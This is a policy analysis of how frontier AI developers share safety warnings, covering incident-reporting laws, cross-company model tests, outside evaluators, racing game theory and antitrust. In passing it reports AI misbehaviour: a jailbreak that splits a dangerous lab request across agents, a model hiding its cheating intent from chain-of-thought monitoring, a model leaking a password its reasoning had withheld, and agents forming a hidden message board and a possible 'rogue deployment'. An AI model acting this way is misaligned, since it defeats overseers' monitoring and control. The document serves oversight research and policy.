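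A warning system can have many contributors and still mostly repeat what is already known. In 2022, Xander Bouwman and colleagues reported on a volunteer group of more than 4,000 people, formed in 2020 to share warnings about online attacks that exploited the pandemic. Its blocklist mostly repeated what industry sources had already reported. An automatic quality check kept out many of the members' own suggestions because no established security tool had flagged them yet. However, only about 25% of the listed web domains related to COVID-19 were already in existing detection systems, compared with 58% of the whole list. The group added most where it had specialised knowledge, but its quality check rejected many of those contributions. An AI forum that accepted only well-confirmed findings could lose early ones in the same way.

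The Forum has some advantages over these systems. With six members, everyone can notice if one never contributes, and a safety researcher at one company may well know her counterpart at another. The Forum could show whether this is enough without revealing how to attack anything. It could publish the number of reports in each category, how many members contributed, how quickly reports reached the others, and how often a recipient found the same flaw in its own model.

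### One finding, three processes

The Forum's May brief separates information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, three things people often confuse. Suppose Ben discovers that his company's model will help with a dangerous laboratory procedure if the user splits the request among several AI agents, none of which sees the whole plan. Nobody seems to have used this method yet.

Information sharing can start at once. Ben's company sends a description of the trick through the Forum, and the other members try it on their own models. One may reply that the trick works on its model too, or that a certain filter stops it. The process has no legal trigger or deadline, so it depends on trust.

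A week later, Ben's company searches its old logs and finds that one customer has already used the trick. It begins incident response, which means containing the problem and repairing the damage. Staff close the customer's account, add a filter and perhaps return to an earlier version of the model. They need to have prepared for these steps in advance. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the Future of Life Institute that it has a round-the-clock duty roster and can return to a previous version of a model worldwide within 12 hours.

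Incident reporting starts if the event meets a legal definition. If the customer made a toxin and one person died, for example, the company may have to notify an authority in writing by a deadline. The report goes one way, from the company to the government.

The rivals learn about the trick only through information sharing, the one process that no law requires. Good incident response could even reduce the pressure to tell them, because once Ben's company has protected its own customers, it no longer has an urgent reason to warn anyone else.

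The Forum warns against letting these processes interfere with each other. It argues that companies would tell it about fewer near-misses if doing so automatically created a duty to report them to a regulator. This is plausible, though one would expect an industry body to argue it. A law could address the problem by protecting voluntary reports of near-misses while still requiring companies to report actual harm.

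### What companies must report to governments

The rules that matter most for frontier developers are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, with enforcement of the AI Act's duties from August 2026 |
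| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | Much the same as in California | A "serious incident", such as a death, a serious cybersecurity breach or disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour notice an authority such as the police | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
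| Do rivals find out? | Only through an anonymised annual summary | Perhaps through the office's annual reports | The code gives them no right to |

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are theft of or tampering with model weights, and loss of control of a model, but each counts only if someone dies or is injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, a term with the same high threshold as in the act's whistleblower rules. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

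The single death in Ben's case would probably not meet the Californian definition, but under the EU code his company would have ten days to report it. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the code also requires a company to send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, including a root cause analysis.

The Hugging Face break-in is a harder case. It injured nobody, so only SB 53's deception clause could apply. That clause excludes tests designed to provoke deception, and lawyers could argue about whether the agents' hacking test was one. The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches seems a better fit. But the AI Act covers models that a company places on the European market, and most of the agents ran on a model OpenAI never planned to release.

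Even mandatory reports do little for other developers in the short run. California's first summary is due in January 2027. If a company reported an incident in February 2027, its rivals might read an anonymous sentence about it eleven months later. That would be far too late for a hazard like OpenAI's, which developed in weeks. A state office could shorten the delay by sending every developer a brief technical alert without the company's name, as aviation safety authorities do, but neither state's law requires this.

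Chinese rules are stricter about reporting. They require DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai to remove unlawful AI-generated content and report it to the authorities. But the Future of Life Institute points out that these duties mainly concern the integrity of information and don't directly address catastrophic risks.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They used models that were already public and relaxed some external filters that would have interfered with the tests. Both published their results that August.

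OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models. The Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override those instructions. They resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to test whether a model makes things up, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, whereas o3 and o4-mini answered more often and got more wrong. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of bad behaviour, and Opus 4 did worse with its written reasoning switched on.

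In one example, Opus 4 recognised in its reasoning that a user was trying to trick it into revealing a password and decided not to reveal it, but then did. A monitor that read only the reasoning might have missed the leak.

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic, in its half of the exercise, found no serious misalignment in any of the OpenAI models it tested. It found o3 the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

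OpenAI advises against drawing sweeping conclusions from the results. It had designed some of the tests to attack its own models, so they could easily have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. It also knew much better how to run its own systems than Anthropic's. These are good reasons not to use the results to rank the models, but they matter less if the purpose is to find faults. A rival's tests are useful because its staff overlook different things, and OpenAI reported that Anthropic had tried some unusual scenarios that OpenAI's own tests didn't emphasise.

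The exercise came late for an early warning, though. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results appeared, so the OpenAI models tested were a generation old. Anthropic's findings also mostly matched problems OpenAI was already working on. Neither company tested the other's unreleased models, where a surprise would have been most useful.

The exercise also depended on goodwill. That August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over alleged breaches of its terms of service, although it promised to keep access open for safety tests.

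### Published research and what stays private

Publishing a finding makes it available to every company at once, including those outside the Forum. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its chain of thought, it learned to hide its intention and often kept cheating. Any developer could read the paper, avoid the same mistake, and assume that its rivals had read it too.

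Some findings are too dangerous to publish before others can respond. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at other member companies. It did something similar with OpenAI's reports on malicious users.

Outside researchers often complain that companies keep much of their safety work private. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for staff to publish and had imposed a six-month embargo on some "strategic" papers about generative AI. The newspaper's sources said the company had also blocked a paper about vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like a hostile act. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security vulnerabilities.

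If the sources were right, a private channel would have suited that paper, since DeepMind could have told OpenAI about the flaws without embarrassing it. Outsiders can't count the papers that companies never publish, so they can't tell whether this case was unusual. Some private work would be of little use to anyone else. Negative results, such as a safeguard that failed, are the most worrying omissions, because several companies may each spend months discovering the same failure.

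### Evaluators as carriers of warnings

An evaluator that works with several developers can see when the same problem appears at more than one of them. In the first half of 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a study described in its *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing.

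METR published this conclusion before the Hugging Face break-in, so the companies had a general warning from a source that had looked inside four of them. But to identify which test run OpenAI should stop, somebody had to connect that conclusion with the odd events in OpenAI's own logs.

Contracts limit what an evaluator can pass on. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. OpenAI provided the model, its raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire. By then, agents at OpenAI had been using an improvised message board for about a month, but METR would have had little chance of discovering it with that access.

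An evaluator can still help without breaking confidentiality. If METR sees a new kind of deception in one company's model, it may be unable to describe it to another company, but it can usually design a general test for that kind of deception and run it on other companies' models too.

Government evaluators are in a similar position. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tests models for national security risks. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert. The agreements let it examine models from at least one developer that the Forum can't reach.

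### Altman's promise of "employee-like access"

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton soon followed, setting out conditions for such arrangements. OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors that month. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these include time for the company to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it.

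In software security, developers normally get time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it, which protects users. But a rival with the same fault may not know about it during that time. An assessor could prevent this by telling other developers in confidence at the start of the delay, if its contract allowed.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's monitors may have missed. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

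Assessors in these roles can see training records and internal monitoring, which METR lacked in June. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, controls its own report subject to redactions, and can reveal which requests OpenAI refused.

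Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as the one behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident. If Transluce found another message board involving a similar model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but it could not publish the finding for Anthropic or Google to read.

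NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer like Ana therefore couldn't confidentially bypass her manager by going to an assessor. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

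Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

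Mowshowitz is pleased that the assessments are happening at all but agrees that they fall short of what Altman promised. His view seems right. Reading private messages would raise privacy and security problems, so a cautious start is defensible, but OpenAI could have explained which parts of the September promise it still intended to keep. Most of the assessments' results will come in 2027.

The White House has persuaded more companies to accept outside audits. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for completing the audits. If several companies choose the same auditor, it may soon learn of a fault at one client that it isn't allowed to disclose to another.

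## Why does competition make companies slow to share and to hold back?

Suppose Ana's company learns that its next model may be dangerous. It can wait for a safeguard or race ahead. Its only rival faces the same choice, and neither knows what the other will do. The table shows how good each outcome would be for Ana's company, in invented units. The rival's payoffs mirror these.

| | Rival waits | Rival races |
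|---|---|---|
| Ana's company waits | 4 | 0 |
| Ana's company races | 3 | 2 |

Both companies do best if both wait, but a company that waits alone loses its market. Let *p* be the probability that the rival waits. On average, waiting is then worth 4*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Waiting is at least as good as racing only if 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3. If Ana's managers think there is a 60% chance that the rival will wait, they will race, even though they would rather both companies waited. If the rival's managers think the same way, both companies race and each ends up with 2 instead of 4.

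Game theorists call this an assurance game. The outcome changes if a lone racer gets 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the first company to automate AI research would capture the whole market. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Waiting is worth 4*p*, which would match that only if *p* were 2, and a probability can't be higher than 1. Ana's company should therefore race even if it is certain the rival will wait. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and again both companies get 2 when they could have had 4.

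### What better assurance can solve

In the assurance game, Ana's company needs only a good reason to expect its rival to wait. An outside evaluator could confirm that the rival has stopped a training run, or the rival could make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Once *p*, the probability that the rival waits, passes 2/3, waiting is in the company's own interest. Reaching that threshold gets harder as the number of rivals grows. If waiting benefits the company only when all four of its rivals wait, and each independently has a 90% chance of waiting, the chance that all four wait is about 66%, just below 2/3.

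In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by racing even if it is sure the other will wait, so somebody has to change the payoffs. A fine of 2 for racing alone would cut the lone racer's payoff from 5 to 3, which is less than the 4 it would get by waiting. Repetition can also help. Suppose each company waits as long as the other does and races forever after a betrayal. A company that betrays the other gets 5 once and then 2 a round, while a company that keeps waiting gets 4 a round, so waiting is at least as good if the chance of another round is always at least 1/3. Repetition may not help if the winner of an AI race takes everything, because there may not be another round.

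Companies' choices depend heavily on which game they think they are in. Executives who mistake an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma will see no point in paying for inspections that would have let everyone wait. The opposite mistake could lead a company to pause and lose its market to a rival that was never going to stop. Two companies that both prefer joint restraint will also race if each believes the other wants to win no matter what. Worried engineers stay silent in a meeting for the same reason, each wrongly assuming that the others aren't worried.

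A warning can change the companies' incentives. Suppose that if either company races, both face an expected loss of *k* from a disaster. Subtracting *k* from every outcome except joint waiting turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game when *k* is above 1. Waiting is then at least as good as racing if *p*, the chance that the other company waits, is at least 2/(*k* + 1). That threshold is about 67% when *k* is 2 and 20% when *k* is 9. Convincing evidence of a hazard could therefore make restraint possible between companies that trust each other no more than before, provided that both believe it.

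A company that is certain its rival will race does better by racing too, however large *k* is, because 2 − *k* is always more than −*k*. Published models differ on how much the danger deters companies from racing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players keep racing however large the shared catastrophe would be. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a risk of disaster that is high relative to their profits prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they can't monitor each other well, this becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out, hoping the others will give up first.

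### Five conditions for cooperation

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Each condition corresponds to a number in the assurance game, so readers can see what changing any one of them would do.

| Condition | Example of a change in the game | Probability of waiting needed from the rival |
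|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* itself rises | Still 67%, but easier to reach |
| Shared upside | Joint waiting is worth 6, not 4 | 40% |
| Low exposure | A lone waiter gets 1, not 0 | 50% |
| Low advantage | A lone racer gets 2, not 3 | 50% |
| Shared downside | Joint racing is worth 1, not 2 | 50% |

Askell and her colleagues think some obstacles to cooperation are misconceptions. People may ignore safety risks, care too much about relative gains, or believe their interests conflict more than they do. The researchers recommend correcting these beliefs and making it common knowledge that companies understand the benefits of cooperating. This is good advice when companies are wrongly pessimistic about cooperation, but it would do less to sway a company that correctly believes winning would make it enormously powerful.

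### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

The two-company game gives each company only two options, but in the model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team chooses how careful to be.

1. There are *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
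3. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
4. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0, teams don't care who wins. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

A team with a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.6. A weaker team, with a capability of 1.2, can beat it by choosing a safety level of 0.4, for a score of 0.8. The weaker team then builds the first powerful AI, with a 60% chance of disaster.

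Armstrong and his colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. In the first case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each extra win is worth *se*, because the team gets *s* instead of *s*(1 − *e*). But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ/(*en*) is 1 or more, the equilibrium is total safety.

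They also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Situation | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams instead of two | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity of 0.5 instead of 1 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
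| µ of 4 instead of 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because each has a smaller chance of winning safely and so less to lose by taking risks. But when teams know only their own capability, adding teams can lower the risk. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers it from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team rarely wins against four others. Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and so does a higher µ, which means that skill counts for more and recklessness for less.

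### Why knowing a rival's capability can raise the danger

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, where *e* = 1 and µ = 2. If neither team knows anything about capabilities, both choose total safety. If the stronger team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of disaster.

If both capabilities are public, the stronger team knows it is only 0.3 ahead. At a safety level of 0.8 it would score 0.7, and the weaker team could beat that with a safety level just below 0.5. At an enmity of 1 the weaker team gets nothing from losing, so it would take that risk. The leader has to keep cutting its precautions until its safety level is 0.3, which raises the chance of disaster to 70%. Its score is then 1.2, which the weaker team could match only by taking no precautions at all.

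A lead of 1 or more would have let the stronger team be completely safe. Public information therefore makes a race safer when one team is clearly ahead, but more dangerous when the teams are close. In the model, complete ignorance is never more dangerous than private or public information. Public information can be safer than private information when enmity and µ are both low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67% if everyone knows all the capabilities and 78% if each team knows only its own.

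Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager returned to the question in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, using a model in which a team that is slightly ahead is more likely, but not certain, to win. They found the same two opposing effects, but the calming one can be larger, so publishing capabilities sometimes makes a race safer. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

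News that a company is losing may be especially harmful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players developed AI less safely when they fell behind. This is consistent with the case in which the teams in Armstrong's model know only their own capability and the weakest take the greatest risks, though the experiment's players had much less at stake than a company's executives.

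None of this is a good reason to hide hazards. In these models of competition, the information is about who is ahead, and every team already understands how dangerous a lack of precautions is. Rivals would learn little about who is ahead from a description of a broken filter. It is harder to share a test result showing that a model can carry out a cyberattack alone, because the result is both a warning and evidence of how capable the company's model is. The company could send its rivals the test and the safeguard but leave out its model's score.

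### What the results depend on

Armstrong and his colleagues assume one race with one winner, where only the winner's precautions matter and every precaution slows a team down. They also assume that the teams feel equal enmity towards each other. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) observes that they give every firm a payoff of zero after a disaster, so a disaster hurts all firms equally.

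Real companies release one model after another, and some precautions make a product more reliable, so customers may pay for them. Many accidents would also hurt the company responsible far more than its rivals, through lawsuits and lost customers, which gives it its own reason to be careful. The percentages in the table are therefore not forecasts. The general lesson that close, hostile races are more dangerous seems more likely to hold, because it depends less on the exact formulas.

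The model also leaves out agreements. Armstrong and his colleagues suggest that teams could build trust, share discoveries or merge, and could agree to take more safety precautions than they would choose alone. They concede that secrecy about capabilities, which their model supports, can undermine the trust such agreements need.

### Why companies keep warnings to themselves

A warning often reveals what is possible. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models firms that must solve one problem before they can start on the next, without knowing how likely they are to succeed. If a firm announces that it has solved the first problem, its rival benefits too. In the model, firms that can choose whether to announce a success do so only if it comes soon after the competition begins. Similarly, an AI developer that warns its rivals about agents working together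 across separate test environments also shows them that this is possible. Besides alerting the rivals' safety teams to a hazard, the warning may give their other teams an idea for a product.

Sharing a safeguard also helps competitors catch up. If Ben's company spends three months learning that one filter fails and another works, a rival that hears the result can spend those months on its next model.

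Lawyers may also advise against putting much in writing. If a model later hurts somebody, an old email describing the danger helps the victim prove that the company could have foreseen it. Sending the same warning to four rivals creates four copies that the company can't control. But a company that knew of a danger and told nobody may look worse in court than one that tried to prevent the harm.

Some companies receive what others share but never contribute, like most participants in Automated Indicator Sharing, the US government's system for passing on signs of cyberattacks. Every company would gain if all of them shared, but each is better off staying silent whatever the others do. This is a prisoner's dilemma unless the companies can exclude a silent member or shame it into contributing.

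A company's own safety rules can discourage it from admitting a danger, even internally. Under Anthropic's old safety framework, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that the company considered this a perverse incentive not to declare that a threshold had been crossed. Engineers who wanted to raise a warning would then have to argue with colleagues who had a strong commercial reason to find the evidence inconclusive.

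### Antitrust law in the United States

Companies also say the law stops them from coordinating. The main American antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most others by whether the agreement harms competition more than it promotes it, a test called the "rule of reason".

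Sharing safety information usually raises fewer antitrust concerns than agreeing to delay new models. A description of a jailbreak contains no prices or launch dates, and in 2014 the two US federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. Agreeing to a delay is much riskier because competitors would be jointly withholding a product from their customers.

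Good motives may not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was unreasonable. AI companies would face the same difficulty if they argued that competition is unsafe and that customers are therefore better off with less of it.

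For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether a joint slowdown for safety would need special protection. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also thinks that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

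A business review letter wouldn't stop customers from suing, and some already have. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, describes a proposed class action that four subscribers to AI services filed on 18 September. They argue that the companies agreed to a slowdown largely on 12 September, when Dario Amodei published his essay and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with it. The complaint also cites the July employee statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. The plaintiffs object to what they call "collective restraint", but accept that each company may slow down by itself.

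The plaintiffs will need to show that the four executives made an agreement, and praising an idea on the same day does not prove that they did. But the suit exposes a real problem. In an assurance game, a company helps by saying publicly that it will wait if the others do, and that statement can look like an offer to collude to an antitrust lawyer.

Amodei anticipated this problem in his essay and wrote that it would help if the US government mediated, or at least enabled, talks between companies. Senators tried to give companies legal cover (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, but the administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).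 Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

Companies can consistently want both regulation and an exemption, since regulation may take years and an exemption could cover the gap. But Ferguson has reason to be wary of a broad exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request "a ruse" and proposes another way to structure safety talks. A narrow permission would be easier to defend. It could cover named safety topics, require an official to attend and keep minutes, exclude prices and customers, and expire after a year unless renewed.

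### Antitrust law in the European Union

Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty forbids agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control" technical development. A joint delay to frontier models could easily fit that description. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. The carmakers held back a technology that would have made their products cleaner, while AI developers would be holding back one they consider dangerous. But the case shows that the Commission will punish a cartel that doesn't involve prices.

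The treaty allows an exception if an agreement improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Companies normally have to judge for themselves whether they qualify, and must prove it if challenged. An agreement to share a test for a dangerous flaw would have a good chance of qualifying, but a promise by all the leading developers to stop training would be much less likely to qualify, especially under the last condition.

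In both jurisdictions, antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a private agreement on joint delay, but it is a poor reason not to tell a rival about a security flaw. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already tell each other about such flaws.

### Safety frameworks that loosen if a rival goes ahead

Developers fear holding back while others go ahead, and their safety frameworks make allowances for this. Anthropic's first framework, published in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor heading for imminent global catastrophe. Williams and Freund describe how the second version widened this clause, so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the framework's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised that it would then press the US government to act.

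OpenAI added a similar clause to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, under which it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall danger.

These clauses are reasonable for a company that fears being the only one to wait, but one breach can spread. If five companies each promise to keep a safeguard only while the other four do, the first to drop it releases the other four from their promises. A company may also misjudge a rival whose safeguards it can't inspect, and loosen its own in response to a lapse that never happened.

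### Anthropic's decision of February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its framework with a new version that dropped its commitment to pause development or deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

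Anthropic mainly argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If careful companies paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post announcing the change. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce clear evidence that could persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies ended. The political climate had also turned against regulation.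 Some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company alone, and Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

The new policy still contains conditional promises. Anthropic will delay as necessary if it has a model that could greatly accelerate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own are worse. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, but rivals can't rely on this permission as they could on a promise.

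Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy began with strong safeguards, which the company could weaken if its rivals didn't match them. The new policy begins with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. In an assurance game, both companies waiting and both companies racing are stable outcomes, so the starting point matters a lot. If every developer promises to be careful once it has strong evidence that all the others are, no developer has to go first, and they may all keep their weaker safeguards.

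The policy also lets Anthropic justify a decision partly by marginal risk, meaning the danger its models add to that from everyone else's. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. Their combined risk is 41%, and if one of them stopped, it would fall only to 34%. Each could truthfully say that it adds less than seven percentage points. However, Anthropic must disclose this kind of reasoning and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust when the reasoning plays a major role.

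Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later saw it more favourably. They think honesty about a company's constraints is better than a promise it wouldn't keep, and they value the new reports in which Anthropic must assess its overall risk, including from some internal models. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards. But they believe losing the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse. They also argue that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for regulation.

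Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to safety promises from any AI company. This loss of trust is harmful even if Anthropic's reasons were good. Developers that want to reach an assurance of 2/3 need their promises to be believed, and a company's next promise is harder to believe after it has withdrawn the last one.

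By July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a wider retreat. The timing fits Williams and Freund's fear, but competition and the political climate were pushing every company to retreat, so Anthropic's example may have made little difference.

### The "MisAnthropic Statement"

On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety announced that it had joined a coalition in signing *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse it of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests, and conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

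The signers disagree about much else. They include Nate Soares of MIRI, who fears human extinction, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) also lists Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and winners of the Nobel and Turing prizes. Some signers run AI companies and may benefit if Anthropic's reputation suffers, but that doesn't explain why so many philosophers and mathematicians signed.

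The statement is right that Anthropic weakened its promises about future safeguards. But "quietly" is unfair to the February decision, because Anthropic announced the new policy the same day and explained its reasons at length. Williams and Freund make the better criticism that the company had let people believe for years that its pause commitment was binding, even though the policy contained an escape clause.

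The signers say they single out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company. A company that uses its caution to attract staff and investors should expect that caution to be scrutinized more closely. But if critics punish only the company that makes safety promises, its rivals may learn not to make any. Comparing what every frontier developer has promised and dropped would avoid this.

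### International rivalry and the excuse of the race

Even if all American companies wanted to wait, they might worry about China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between states could encourage them to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, and could make each fear that the balance of power was shifting against it. Historians since Thucydides have listed such shifts among the causes of war. The race could also end with humanity losing control of AI altogether. States have more to lose than companies do if they wait while their rivals don't, and no court can enforce a contract between states.

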